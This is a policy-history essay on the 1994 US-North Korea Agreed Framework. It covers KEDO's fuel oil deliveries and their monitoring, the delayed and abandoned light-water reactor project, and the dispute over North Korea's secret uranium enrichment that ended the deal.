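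KEDO gave North Korea its first delivery schedule in February 1999. It was provisional and covered only the months to October. KEDO warned that the timing depended on funding, which needed the "approval of the legislatures of the countries that provide that funding".

By then KEDO's finances had improved. Oil was cheaper, donors were giving more, and KEDO had cut its debt to $21 million by September 1999. But oil prices had begun to rise again, and that month it needed an extra $18.1 million from the United States to finish the year's deliveries and start on the next year's.

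### Tracking the oil inside North Korea

The Agreed Framework allowed North Korea to use the oil only for heating and electricity. In 1995, the State Department disclosed that North Korea might have diverted a "small portion" of the first shipment to other uses. KEDO started installing meters that August, first at Sonbong and later at the other six plants, to measure the oil flowing to the boilers.

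North Korean staff faxed the readings to KEDO every two weeks and mailed the printouts. The early equipment did not store past readings or print the time and date, so in March 1997 KEDO began adding recorders that logged each day's consumption. KEDO staff and a contractor, Fluor Daniel, visited two or three times a year, on dates agreed with North Korea, to maintain the equipment and copy the stored data. By April 1999, installing and maintaining the equipment had cost $2.4 million, about 1 per cent of the cost of the oil.

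The meters were accurate when they worked, with an error of at most 1 to 3 per cent, but North Korea's unstable electricity supply often stopped them. In 1998, they ran 96 per cent of the time at Sonbong and all year at Pukchang, but only 54 per cent of the time at Pyongyang and never at Chongjin. If Pyongyang burned its oil evenly through the year, about an eighth of all the oil used in 1998 went unmetered at Pyongyang and Chongjin. Neither KEDO nor Fluor Daniel found signs of tampering.

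A meter failure at Sonbong looked more suspicious. The meters stopped on 18 January 1999, and KEDO got them working again on 26 April. During the outage, North Korea reported that the plant was burning an average of 17,300 tonnes a fortnight, compared with 10,700 before the failure and 11,500 after it. Over fourteen weeks, the increase came to about 46,000 tonnes, nearly a tenth of a year's supply. A Fluor Daniel representative said that burning that much would have required all three boilers to run continuously at close to their highest recorded levels, although the plant normally used one or two at a time.

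North Korean officials said that a winter shortage of hydropower had forced the plant to burn more oil, and that some oil had leaked from an open storage pit. Consumption had not risen similarly in the previous three winters, and KEDO could not check the leak because it had no instruments at the pit. Reported consumption at Sonbong had also been unusually high between April and July 1996, before KEDO installed a recorder there.

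Storage was the biggest gap in the monitoring. At the end of June 1999, North Korea held about 110,000 tonnes of KEDO's oil in tanks and open pits. KEDO calculated this figure by subtracting the consumption North Korea reported from the amount delivered, so if North Korea had overstated consumption to hide a diversion, the diversion would not have shown up in this figure. Nobody monitored the railcars and pipelines that carried the oil from the ports, and North Korea did not have to keep it separate from oil from other sources. American officials had considered monitoring storage when they designed the system, but decided that it would add little and would be impractical because it would require separate tanks for KEDO's oil.

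North Korea said it kept such large stocks because deliveries were irregular. This was plausible, so KEDO's late deliveries also made the oil harder to track.

State Department officials acknowledged some evidence that North Korea had used perhaps 5 per cent of the oil for unauthorised purposes, but said there was no clear evidence of significant diversion. They relied on satellites and other intelligence sources as well as KEDO's meters. GAO told Congress in October 1999 that the 5 per cent came to 75,000 tonnes, out of the 1.5 million delivered when officials made the estimate. Deliveries had passed that total by the end of February 1999, so the estimate cannot cover all of the Sonbong failure. If North Korea also diverted all of the extra 46,000 tonnes, the share would rise to about 6 per cent of the oil delivered by July 1999. The true figure could be higher, since nobody could account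 for the oil in storage, but the record contains no sign of large-scale diversion.

The officials also argued that North Korea had little reason to divert the oil, because heavy fuel oil has few uses beyond heat and power and yields little petrol or diesel. That is mostly convincing, although ships can also burn it and some reports alleged that North Korea had sold part of it abroad. But metering the oil could not rule out substitution. Five of the seven plants burned both coal and oil, so KEDO's oil may have freed coal for other users, including the army, without North Korea breaking any rule.

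### The end of the shipments

The oil became much more expensive after 1999. In November 2002, the Congressional Research Service (2002) put the cost at more than $100 million a year. American contributions to KEDO, which paid for administration as well as oil, reached $90.5 million in 2002, three times the upper end of Christopher's estimate. These contributions totaled about $400 million between 1995 and 2002.

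On 14 November 2002, six weeks after American officials confronted North Korea over uranium enrichment, KEDO's executive board suspended the oil shipments. KEDO (2002) said that the suspension would begin with the December shipment, and that future deliveries would depend on "concrete and credible actions" to dismantle the enrichment programme. A tanker carrying 47,000 tonnes was already on its way. *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea* (Los Angeles Times, 2002) reported that the tanker had orders to slow down while the governments argued over what to do, and that the board then let it deliver its cargo. *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea* (Kerr, 2002) reported that the last scheduled shipment arrived on 18 November.

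Because the oil was delivered in separate cargoes, the payments could be stopped within weeks. North Korea's foreign ministry said on 21 November that the suspension violated the Agreed Framework and blamed the United States for the deal's collapse. The United States gave KEDO another $2.3 million in 2003, but the White House (2003) ruled out spending any of that year's contribution on oil.

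## The light-water reactors: financing, sequence and delay

North Korea was to receive oil only until the first light-water reactor was running. The two reactors were by far the larger payment, at an estimated $4.6 billion. That was more than ten times the amount the United States gave KEDO between 1995 and 2002, which was about $400 million.

### Who would pay

On 20 October 1994, the day before the signing, President Clinton wrote to the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Il. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), he promised to use the "full powers of my office" to facilitate the financing and construction of the reactors. If the project failed for reasons beyond North Korea's control, he would use the same powers to provide reactors from the United States.

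The second promise was worth more than the first, but Clinton made it "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". Both promises applied only while North Korea kept to the deal. Clinton also pledged the powers of his office, which he had to leave by January 2001, two years before the reactors' target date.

The American government had deliberately avoided a firmer commitment. State Department officials told GAO in 1996 that a legal obligation to provide the reactors would not have been in the US interest, because they wanted to be free to respond to North Korea's behaviour. They pointed out that the two governments "decided" to take certain actions in the preamble, where a binding text would normally say "agreed". GAO found the wording less clear than the officials did, but accepted that the Agreed Framework was a non-binding political agreement. North Korea got a binding contract only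 later, from KEDO, and Congress did not formally approve that either.

Congress had been told that the deal would cost the United States little. In *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* (2006), Kenneth Quinones, who worked on North Korea at the State Department, recalled that Robert Gallucci promised Congress in November 1994 that South Korea and Japan would pay for the deal as part of their share of the cost of keeping American forces in the region. The Republicans won control of Congress that month and held the administration to his promise. According to Lawrence, the hearings that followed led to a ban on spending any American money on the reactors. Politicians in Seoul and Tokyo felt slighted when Washington assumed that their governments would cover 90 per cent of the cost.

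The two governments eventually committed slightly more than that. The Japan Times' *Japan signs pact for North Korea reactors* (2000) gives South Korea's pledge as $3.22 billion, or 70 per cent, and Japan's as 116.5 billion yen, then about $1 billion. This left a gap of nearly $400 million, which KEDO hoped other countries would fill.

Formally, North Korea was buying the reactors on credit. It would repay KEDO in cash or goods, without interest, over the 20 years after each reactor was completed, with nothing due for the first three years. Discounted at 5 per cent a year, full repayment would have been worth less than 60 per cent of the sum lent. Aoki reports in *KEDO* (2017) that some KEDO members thought repayment unlikely.

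### The dispute over a South Korean design

South Korea wanted its own reactor model built in return for its money. Gallucci seems to have preferred Russian reactors, according to Aoki, but Japan did not want them nearby so soon after the Chernobyl accident. The South Korean model was based on American technology, but at talks in Berlin in September 1994 North Korea insisted on a reactor wholly American in design and origin.

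In March 1995, the United States, South Korea and Japan wrote the "Korean standard nuclear plant model" into KEDO's founding agreement ("The World and Japan" Database, 1995). Two days later, North Korea's foreign ministry called this a declaration that the United States would break the deal. In *The Unfinished Project* (2006), Chang Sun Sup, who chaired KEDO's executive board, explained that North Korea called the South Korean reactor a "Trojan Horse" because it feared that an influx of South Korean people and goods would open up the country and lead to its absorption by the South.

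American and North Korean negotiators settled the matter in Kuala Lumpur that June by leaving South Korea out of the description of the reactors. Under their joint statement, posted online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), KEDO would choose the model, which would be an advanced version of a "U.S.-origin design". On the same day, KEDO's board met in Seoul and chose the South Korean model and a South Korean main contractor. Gallucci told reporters there was "absolutely no ambiguity about the reactor model", according to the transcript published by the US Information Agency (*Gallucci*, 1995).

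North Korea did get some visible American involvement, as US citizens would lead KEDO's delegations and an American firm would coordinate the project. But the dispute delayed the supply contract. The United States and North Korea had aimed to conclude it by April 1995, and KEDO and North Korea signed it on 15 December that year.

### The paired steps

The supply agreement tied KEDO's schedule to a series of North Korean steps. The White House fact sheet in USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995) calls the two "mutually conditional". The table combines that fact sheet with Lawrence's chart of the agreement's third annex and GAO's 1997 account of the plans for the spent fuel.

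| KEDO and its members | North Korea | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton sends his letter; oil deliveries start | Freezes its plants and keeps the spent fuel under IAEA surveillance | Yes |
| KEDO is founded and signs the supply agreement | Allows ordinary inspections of sites outside the freeze | Yes |
| KEDO completes a "significant portion" of the first reactor, without key nuclear components | Complies fully with safeguards and opens a suspected nuclear waste site | No |
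| KEDO starts delivering the first reactor's key nuclear components | Starts sending the 8,000 spent fuel rods abroad | No |
| KEDO finishes the first reactor | Finishes sending the rods abroad and starts dismantling the frozen plants | No |
| KEDO finishes the second reactor | Finishes dismantling the plants | No |

The negotiators devised the third step to break a deadlock. North Korea would not open the suspected sites until it saw substantial progress on the reactors, and American law barred the export of a reactor's nuclear components to a country in poor standing with the IAEA. The American delegation asked experts in Washington what percentage of a reactor could be built before any nuclear components arrived. The negotiators called the result the "percent solution". Gary Samore, who worked on non-proliferation at the National Security Council, told Lawrence that the aim was to give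 North Korea a reason to comply, "because the project would halt if they didn't".

North Korea also kept some protection, since it would still have its old plants and spent fuel if KEDO abandoned the project at that point.

KEDO and its members would have kept some influence after the last step. KEDO was to supply only the first load of fuel for each reactor, and North Korea would have had to buy the rest abroad. North Korea also promised not to reprocess the new reactors' spent fuel and to let it be taken out of the country if KEDO asked.

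### How either side could stall

Each step depended on the one before, so any delay held up everything after it. North Korea could cause delays in several ways. KEDO could not dig the foundations until North Korea's nuclear regulator issued a construction permit, and it would later have needed the regulator's permits to test and operate the reactors. KEDO also had to negotiate eight further protocols with North Korea, on matters such as transport. One set of talks stalled over North Korea's demand that KEDO's ships switch off their navigation and communication systems when entering port. North Korea dropped the demand after its negotiators won over the military.

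In 2001, North Korea withdrew its labourers from the site and demanded higher pay. KEDO replaced them with workers from Uzbekistan, mostly ethnic Koreans. Aoki writes that this cost more than the pay rise would have, but some KEDO members wanted to show that they would not give in to demands they thought unreasonable.

KEDO's own members caused delays, some over matters unrelated to North Korea. Japanese officials held up an environmental report because it called the Sea of Japan the "East Sea", the Korean name. Japan also hesitated to approve extra money for concrete anchors that met American standards, because it feared setting a precedent for construction at home.

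The later steps posed harder problems. North Korea would have needed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States before it could receive components from American firms. KEDO told GAO that it would ship no fuel until it had full protection against claims arising from a nuclear accident. That protection depended partly on laws that North Korea had not yet passed. Unless North Korea let the IAEA start checking its past plutonium production early, KEDO would have had to stop work on a partly built reactor and wait years for the agency to finish.

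North Korea's electricity grid was another obstacle. It could not have carried the output of even one reactor, and there was no separate power supply to run the cooling pumps if a reactor shut down. GAO put the cost of upgrading the grid at up to $750 million in 1996, and Aoki later put it at more than $1 billion. KEDO and the United States held that North Korea should pay, but North Korea had not agreed to. Even if KEDO had finished the reactors on time, North Korea could not have used them until someone funded the upgrade.

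### From a 2003 target to termination

The target date of 2003 allowed about nine years from the signing of the Agreed Framework, and KEDO took more than five of them to reach a full construction contract. According to KEDO's *Light Water Reactor Project*, the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the South Korean utility that was KEDO's main contractor, started preparing the site in August 1997 under a preliminary contract eventually worth just over $93 million. The main contract, worth $4.18 billion, was signed on 15 December 1999. It took effect on 3 February 2000, after South Korean and Japanese state banks had agreed to lend the money.

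The site, Kumho, was a rural stretch of the north-east coast where the Soviet Union had once promised to build reactors. KEPCO had to provide housing, roads, a clinic, electricity and drinking water for the workforce. It removed 5.4 million cubic metres of rock and soil, levelling a 60-metre hill. KEDO started excavating the reactors' foundations in early September 2001, after North Korea issued the permit. It poured the first concrete in August 2002, almost eight years after the deal. According to the Arms Control Association, the first reactor could then have been running by 2008 at the earliest.

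Two months later, American officials confronted North Korea over uranium enrichment. KEDO's board first stopped the oil shipments but kept building the reactors. Chang describes an "invisible slowdown", meant to put pressure on North Korea without an open break. KEDO postponed work on the second reactor in February 2003 and continued slowly on the first. It suspended the whole project for a year from 1 December 2003, then for another year.

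By then KEDO's members disagreed about whether to continue. The State Department said in January 2004 that it saw no future for the project. Japan lost interest too, as public anger grew over North Korea's past abductions of Japanese citizens. South Korea, which was paying most of the bill, tried to keep the project alive. In July 2005 it gave up and offered instead to send North Korea two million kilowatts of electricity, as much as the two reactors would have produced, if the North dismantled its nuclear programme. The last KEDO workers left Kumho by ship on 8 January 2006. According to KEDO, its board terminated the project on 31 May, citing North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to carry out its side of the supply agreement.

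Chang put spending at $1.5 billion and the project at 35 per cent complete. Lawrence puts spending at nearly $2 billion. The 35 per cent must include design work, site preparation and stored components, because little of the reactor buildings had been built. At the first reactor, KEPCO had installed eight rings of the containment building's steel lining and poured the outer concrete up to the third ring. The turbine halls consisted only of a thin layer of concrete on the ground.

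Construction stopped well before North Korea owed full inspections, because the "significant portion" that would have triggered them included the containment structure and the turbine building. Until those inspections were due, the paired steps required only the freeze and ordinary inspections, and North Korea kept to both at the declared sites until December 2002. The charge that it broke the deal before that date rests on its enrichment programme, which the supply agreement's timetable did not mention.

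### Why reactors instead of ordinary power stations

Coal or oil power stations would have been cheaper than reactors, faster to build and easier to connect to the grid. At a Senate hearing in January 1995, the non-proliferation expert Gary Milhollin said that nobody outside North Korea seemed to know why it wanted light-water reactors. The deal's supporters conceded that ordinary power stations would have been better but said that North Korea would not have accepted them.

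Lawrence thinks they missed the point of the reactors. He starts from what the political scientist James Fearon calls a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. North Korea's ability to make plutonium was the main reason the United States was negotiating with it. After dismantling its plants, North Korea would have had nothing left to bargain with, and the United States would have had little reason to keep its promises on trade and diplomatic relations. A signed promise could not solve this, because the United States could break it once North Korea could no longer respond.

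North Korea therefore needed the United States to do something that was expensive and hard to undo. Building the plant accounts for about 70 per cent of the cost of nuclear power, and the builders recover their money only if the plant runs well for decades. North Korea would also need foreign fuel, technical help and accident insurance for as long as the reactors ran. On Lawrence's account, this would have given both sides a lasting stake in good relations. Outsiders could have built ordinary power stations for less money and then left, because those stations could have burned fuel from almost any supplier.

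Lawrence reads the paired steps the same way. KEDO could halt construction at any time, but it could not recover the money it had spent. North Korea could restart its small reactor, but its plants would decay while idle. Each step would therefore show that the side taking it was serious and make the next step a little safer for the other side.

His evidence comes partly from interviews with American officials who negotiated or carried out the deal. Gallucci told him in 2018 that the North Koreans wanted the United States to be "on the hook", and that the reactors would have left it "hardwired in". Thomas Fingar, another former official, said the Americans saw the reactors as "an instrument to manage the relationship".

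Lawrence also draws on declassified documents. A State Department intelligence summary from July 1993 described an argument inside the North Korean government. Conservatives warned that the reactors would make the country dependent on foreigners, while others wanted them as an opening to the West. A status report from August 1994 noted that North Korea saw the reactors as a sign of American good faith. Years later, North Korea's foreign ministry called them "a physical guarantee" for building confidence.

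The dispute over the reactor design fits his argument well. A government that wanted only electricity would have cared little about who built the reactors, but North Korea risked the whole deal over it. If North Korea's purpose was to bind the United States, South Korean reactors bought with South Korean money served that purpose poorly.

Two of Lawrence's interviewees, Mitchell Reiss and Samore, disagreed with him. Both led later negotiations with North Korea, and they thought the Americans had agreed to reactors only because North Korea demanded them. Reiss called them "the shiny new toy". Samore said the North Koreans, when pressed, explained only that Kim Il Sung, Kim Jong Il's father and predecessor, had said so. Reiss and Samore both blamed the deal's collapse entirely on North Korean cheating.

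Lawrence replies that the choice was already fixed when Reiss and Samore took over, so they never had to consider its purpose. He adds that when they talked about American strategy, both described the reactors much as he does. Reiss said that the long work of training operators and upgrading the grid would have meant "we'd be all over that country". These descriptions show that American officials found a use for the reactors, but not why North Korea asked for them.

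The evidence on North Korea's motives is more mixed than Lawrence suggests. The Soviet Union had promised North Korea light-water reactors in the mid-1980s, so North Korea wanted them before it had any deal with Washington to secure. The fear of South Korean influence that Chang describes could also explain the quarrel over the design. Quinones recalls that at the Berlin talks the Americans offered two coal-fired power stations to replace the electricity North Korea would lose by shutting down its reactor. North Korea refused and took fuel oil instead. If it wanted investments that the United States could not easily reverse, the power stations would have served better than oil, unless it feared that they would end up replacing the light-water reactors.

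Lawrence argues that the reactors cannot be seen as both a reward and a commitment. That seems too strong. North Korea was desperately short of electricity, and it could have valued both the power and the foreign money invested in the reactors. His account is most convincing about the order of the steps, because the negotiators wrote that down in 1995, long before anyone had to defend the deal's record. It is least certain about what North Korea's leaders wanted, since he had no access to their internal papers and relied on public statements and what they told foreigners.

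### Why the delay mattered

If the reactors were simply a reward, the delay hurt North Korea less than it appears. Its grid could not yet have carried their electricity. The oil was supposed to continue until the first reactor ran, so a slip from 2003 to 2008 would have entitled North Korea to another 2.5 million tonnes, which would have cost KEDO more than $500 million at the 2002 price. On this view, the United States also had reason to regret the delay, because it put off full inspections, the removal of the spent fuel and the dismantling of the old plants. KEDO could have made up for the delay with more oil or a firmer schedule.

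If the reactors were a commitment, the delay did more damage, because it made the United States look less serious. North Korea froze its plants within weeks. Five years later, KEDO was still working under a contract worth about 2 per cent of the project's estimated cost. North Korea could not easily tell whether the cause was slow paperwork or a loss of interest in Washington, and its own two unfinished reactors were deteriorating while it waited. A cautious government would want a fallback. Lawrence thinks this explains why North Korea started buying centrifuge equipment in 1997, though that explanation depends on when and why the enrichment programme began.

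By Lawrence's own reasoning, speed alone would not have solved the problem. Fearon distinguishes between money already spent, which shows that a government was serious when it spent it, and arrangements that would penalize the government for backing out later. A half-built reactor is mostly money already spent. It produces no power and earns nothing, so the builder loses little more by walking away. The reactors would have firmly bound KEDO's members only after starting up, and by then North Korea would already have sent its spent fuel abroad.

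The money also came from the wrong country. North Korea had wanted the reactors to secure the commitment of the United States, but the United States put no money into them. Lawrence accepts that passing the cost to its allies weakened the American commitment and let the Bush administration leave the deal with little political damage. The way the project ended supports him, since South Korea, which had paid the most, stayed with it the longest.

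## Secret enrichment and the collapse of the deal

When KEDO poured concrete for the first reactor in August 2002, the American envoy Charles Pritchard travelled to the site. His government had learned a few weeks earlier that North Korea was buying far more centrifuge parts than before. In October, another American envoy went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. By mid-January 2003, North Korea had expelled the IAEA's inspectors and announced it was leaving the NPT.

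### The evidence for an enrichment programme

Nobody outside North Korea has a full record of the programme, and the evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

| Date | Reported step | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1980s | North Korea starts research and buys vacuum equipment in Europe | Moderate: analysts infer the purpose from the type of equipment and the suppliers |
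| From 1993 | North Korea deals with A. Q. Khan's laboratory in Pakistan | Strong for missiles, moderate for early nuclear help |
| Between 1997 and 2002 | Khan supplies one to two dozen centrifuges | Strong: Pakistan's president confirmed it, but accounts of the date differ |
| 2001–03 | North Korea buys centrifuge materials in bulk | Strong for the purchases, weaker for the scale of the plan |
| 2002 | North Korea is building a production plant | Weak: American officials did not know where it was |
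| November 2010 | North Korea has 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon | Strong: American scientists saw the hall |

*North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (Heinonen, 2020) describes how North Korea early on bought vacuum equipment from European companies that were also involved in the enrichment efforts of Iran, Iraq, Libya and Pakistan. When its first attempts at enrichment ran into difficulties, it turned to Pakistan for help. Khan ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb, and he sold the technology abroad. His laboratory's ties with North Korea grew after Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's prime minister, visited Pyongyang in 1993 to acquire missile technology. The IAEA later had information that nuclear cooperation was part of the missile agreement.

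Heinonen writes that Pakistan supplied about two dozen centrifuges and a little uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president at the time of the 2002 crisis, later put the number of centrifuges at 12 to 20. Heinonen dates the delivery to some time after 1997, while other accounts say 2000 or 2002.

A couple of dozen centrifuges can't produce a useful amount of enriched uranium, but engineers can copy them. Heinonen's rule of thumb is that an experienced developer needs a year to test single machines, two more to test cascades (groups of linked centrifuges), and another two to build a demonstration plant with 1,000 to 2,000 machines. He concluded that North Korea could have had such a plant in 2005 at the earliest.

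American intelligence agencies noticed some of this as it happened. A 1999 Department of Energy document, cited in *The United States, North Korea, and the End of the Agreed Framework* (Pollack, 2003), said that North Korea was in the "early stages" of developing an enrichment capability with Pakistan. Robert Einhorn, then a senior State Department official, called the information from those years "sketchy". In June 2002, an intelligence estimate still described at most a growing belief that North Korea had a research project, according to the Arms Control Association's *Doubts Rise on North Korea's Uranium-Enrichment Program*. In July, new intelligence showed a sharp rise in purchases of components, and by September the agencies had concluded that North Korea was pursuing production.

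The CIA told Congress on 19 November 2002 that, by its estimate, North Korea had started the centrifuge programme about two years earlier and had begun seeking materials in large quantities in 2001. It also said North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year, perhaps as soon as mid-decade. The Federation of American Scientists has posted the paper online.

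Such a plant would have needed thousands of centrifuges. Pollack cites the physicist Richard Garwin, who calculated that 1,300 high-performance machines would take about three years to make 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for one bomb of the simplest design. An implosion bomb, which compresses its core with explosives, might need somewhat less than half as much. On these figures, making two implosion bombs a year would require nearly 4,000 centrifuges, and making two of the simpler bombs would require almost 8,000. North Korea's machines may have performed worse than Garwin assumed, so it may have needed more.

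### Doubts, and the plant of 2010

The estimate soon lost support. Albright (2007) argued in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant* that it rested mainly on North Korea's attempts to buy thousands of aluminium tubes from Germany and Russia, some of which succeeded. The tubes matched the outer casing of a P-2, the more advanced of the two Pakistani designs. But they were easy to buy, and there was no sign that North Korea was buying the more sensitive parts in similar quantities. It might have put the tubes in storage, bought them for another country, or started to expand and then stopped. Albright accepted that North Korea had a small programme. He also pointed out that the CIA had recently misread Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes.

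American officials became more cautious too. Joseph DeTrani, the senior intelligence official for North Korea, told a Senate hearing in early 2007 that the agencies had "high confidence" that North Korea had sought equipment for a production-scale programme. KPBS (2007) reported that he had only "mid-confidence" that the programme still existed. That November, the Congressional Research Service (2007) reported that officials did not know where it was based. However, not everyone thought the programme was small. A former State Department official had told the Arms Control Association that North Korea had probably imported components for 3,000 to 5,000 centrifuges.

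North Korea denied having any programme. In 2008, foreign ministry officials told Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, that they considered the matter settled. According to Hecker (2011), they said American specialists had been allowed to examine the aluminium tubes at a missile factory. A year later, North Korea announced that it had begun enriching uranium experimentally.

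On 12 November 2010, North Korean officials took Hecker and two Stanford colleagues into a renovated building at Yongbyon. Hecker had expected at most a few small cascades of centrifuges, but he saw more than a thousand centrifuges in neat lines in a modern hall (Hecker 2010, *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*). The chief engineer said that the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades and a capacity of 8,000 separative work units (SWU, a measure of isotope separation) a year. Hecker estimated that the plant could produce 2 tonnes of reactor fuel a year or, if reconfigured, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for one or two bombs. He could not confirm that the machines were running.

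Hecker had toured the same building in February 2008, when it was a fuel rod workshop, and American technicians had access to it until April 2009. North Korea had therefore fitted it out in about nineteen months, at the most closely watched nuclear site in the country, without outsiders noticing. In his slides for a talk, *Return trip to North Korea*, Hecker (2010) judged that the system would have required many years of development and that North Korea had probably built and tested it elsewhere first.

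The hall confirmed that North Korea had a serious programme, but it was built too late to be the plant that the CIA had described in 2002. Its capacity was near the bottom of the CIA's range, and it appeared about five years after the earliest date the agency had given. So the CIA was right about what North Korea wanted but probably expected it too soon, unless another plant was already running elsewhere. DeTrani, who had been only moderately confident in 2007, told the Senate in 2013 that officials had judged that this plant and other undisclosed ones were making uranium for weapons (DeTrani 2013). The blog Arms Control Wonk (2010) observed that the argument about 2002 had always been over the scale of the cheating.

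### Whether enrichment broke the deal

The freeze did not cover centrifuge plants, so the legal case rests on North Korea's promise to "consistently take steps to implement" the 1992 Joint Declaration. In that declaration, the two Koreas agreed that they "shall not possess nuclear reprocessing and uranium enrichment facilities" (Kerr 2002, *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*).

Pollack gives several reasons why North Korea might have thought it had some room to pursue enrichment. In 2002 it had no working enrichment plant to declare, and it did not yet have to open undeclared sites to inspectors. The NPT allows members to enrich uranium for reactor fuel if they declare the plant and accept inspections. North Korea could also say that it would eventually need fuel for the two light-water reactors, since KEDO had promised only the first load for each.

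These arguments are weak. A government buying parts for an enrichment plant is not taking steps to implement a ban on such plants. The declaration also banned reprocessing plants, and North Korea still had one, but the Agreed Framework froze that plant and set a time for its dismantling. It made no similar allowance for enrichment. The fuel argument is also weak, because the reactors were at least six years from running and part of their appeal to the United States was that North Korea would depend on foreign fuel. In *The Agreed Framework is Dead*, written as the news broke, Hayes (2002) could find no innocent explanation for the programme.

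Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly, who made the accusation in Pyongyang, said that North Korea had also violated the NPT and its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. This was harder to establish, because the NPT bans acquiring nuclear weapons and enrichment can serve civilian purposes. The United States had not located an enrichment plant or shown that North Korea had put nuclear material in one. *Did North Korea Cheat* argues that Washington complicated later talks by failing to distinguish civilian from military enrichment.

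North Korea therefore broke its commitment on the Joint Declaration while keeping the freeze at the five declared sites. The Agreed Framework described the oil as compensation for energy lost through the freeze, so when KEDO stopped the oil, it stopped paying for a freeze that North Korea was still maintaining.

The United States had not kept all its promises either. It had agreed to give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, but a leaked 2002 review of American nuclear policy listed North Korea as a possible target. It had also agreed to ease trade restrictions within three months, but most of the easing came in 2000. According to Pollack, however, North Korea repeatedly blocked an American liaison office in Pyongyang. In March 2002, the Bush administration declined to certify that North Korea was complying fully, but waived the certification requirement so that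 KEDO's funding could continue.

### Kelly's visit and what Kang said

The administration did not act on the new intelligence at once. Secretary of State Colin Powell already knew about it when he met North Korea's foreign minister in Brunei on 31 July 2002, and later said that "we wanted to move forward". Pollack thinks that a Japanese initiative changed the timing. In late August, Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi told American officials that he was about to visit Pyongyang. At the summit in September, Kim Jong Il apologised for abductions of Japanese citizens. Japan could provide large amounts of aid, and Washington faced the risk that North Korea would make a diplomatic breakthrough without having to curb its enrichment programme. A week after the summit, the United States announced Kelly's trip.

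Kelly visited Pyongyang from 3 to 5 October. His instructions did not allow him to negotiate. North Korea had to dismantle the enrichment programme before the two governments could discuss anything else. He presented no specific evidence of the programme, and Vice-Minister Kim Gye Gwan angrily called the accusation a fabrication. Senior North Korean officials then met through the night, and the next day Kelly saw Kang Sok Ju, the first vice-minister, who had signed the Agreed Framework.

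The two sides disagree about what Kang said. Kelly said Kang made it "quite clear" that North Korea was pursuing highly enriched uranium and considered the Agreed Framework "nullified". The journalist Don Oberdorfer, who spoke to North Korean officials a month later, reported that Kang had told Kelly North Korea was "entitled to have nuclear weapons" because of the American threat, and that the Americans decided after some debate that this was an admission. Kang also told Oberdorfer's group that the deal was hanging by "a thread", which implies that it had not yet ended.

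North Korea's foreign ministry used similar wording on 25 October, claiming a right to nuclear weapons and to "any type of weapon more powerful than that". The officials who met Oberdorfer did not deny the enrichment programme, but would neither confirm nor deny that it had existed before President Bush took office. From August 2003, North Korea flatly denied having such a programme, according to Heinonen. Albright quotes a former senior American official as saying that the admission "isn't as clear-cut in the transcript" as people later claimed.

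The enrichment programme existed whatever Kang said about it. His words matter more in judging who ended the deal, because Kelly and Powell both cited the claim that North Korea had declared the deal nullified. If Kang instead made an ambiguous threat, as the foreign ministry's statement suggests, the United States had more choice about what to do next.

North Korea's foreign ministry also offered to address American security concerns if the United States recognised North Korea's sovereignty, signed a non-aggression treaty and did not hinder its economic development. Kelly confirmed that the North Koreans had suggested something similar. Powell said on 26 October that the United States would not negotiate over dismantling the enrichment programme.

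### From the oil cut-off to withdrawal

The Bush administration was openly divided. On 19 October, senior officials told the *New York Times* that the Agreed Framework "as we know it is dead". Five days later, a State Department official told the *Washington Post* that the government had made no such decision, and another official responded by complaining of "a State Department in revolt". KEDO was still working in North Korea, and an oil shipment had arrived on 18 October.

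At American urging, KEDO's board decided on 14 November to suspend the oil shipments from December. A week later, North Korea declared that the deal had collapsed, arguing that the oil was the only part the United States had carried out. It rejected an IAEA resolution of 29 November calling for its immediate compliance. On 12 December, it announced that it would restart the frozen plants and resume building the larger reactors, blaming an energy shortage after the loss of the oil. Restarting the reactor could have done little to relieve the shortage, because Yongbyon had no power lines to the national grid.

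Within two weeks, North Korean staff had disabled the IAEA's seals and cameras. On 27 December, North Korea announced that it would expel the inspectors, who had by then reported that 2,000 fresh fuel rods, about a quarter of a full load, were in the small reactor.

On 10 January 2003, eight weeks after the decision on the oil, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. No state had left the treaty before. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already given all but one day of that notice in 1993, before suspending its earlier withdrawal. It said it had "no intention to make nuclear weapons" and that its nuclear work would be limited to peaceful purposes such as electricity. The Arms Control Association still describes North Korea's status under the treaty as ambiguous.

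Pollack thinks the speed of these steps suggests careful planning. He writes that North Korea might eventually have restarted its plutonium plants anyway, but the oil cut-off made this much easier to justify. Bush administration officials avoided calling the events a crisis. They were preparing for war with Iraq and did not want a second confrontation, and they also hoped to deny North Korea the direct talks it wanted.

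### Why North Korea pursued enrichment

One explanation is that North Korea meant to cheat from the start, since it had done some enrichment research before 1994 and its dealings with Khan's laboratory grew the year before it signed. But early research does not show that it had already decided to build a production plant, and the CIA dated the start of the centrifuge programme to about 2000, six years after the signing. Meanwhile, North Korea let its two unfinished reactors decay, giving up nearly all of its planned plutonium capacity, when a government that only wanted weapons would have done better to finish the reactors.

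In 2006, Kelly indicated that North Korea had possessed "way over a thousand" centrifuges since about 1998, which would mean it was cheating on a large scale by the deal's fourth year. But no published evidence supports this claim, and it conflicts with the CIA's dates and with Pakistan's figure of no more than 20 complete machines.

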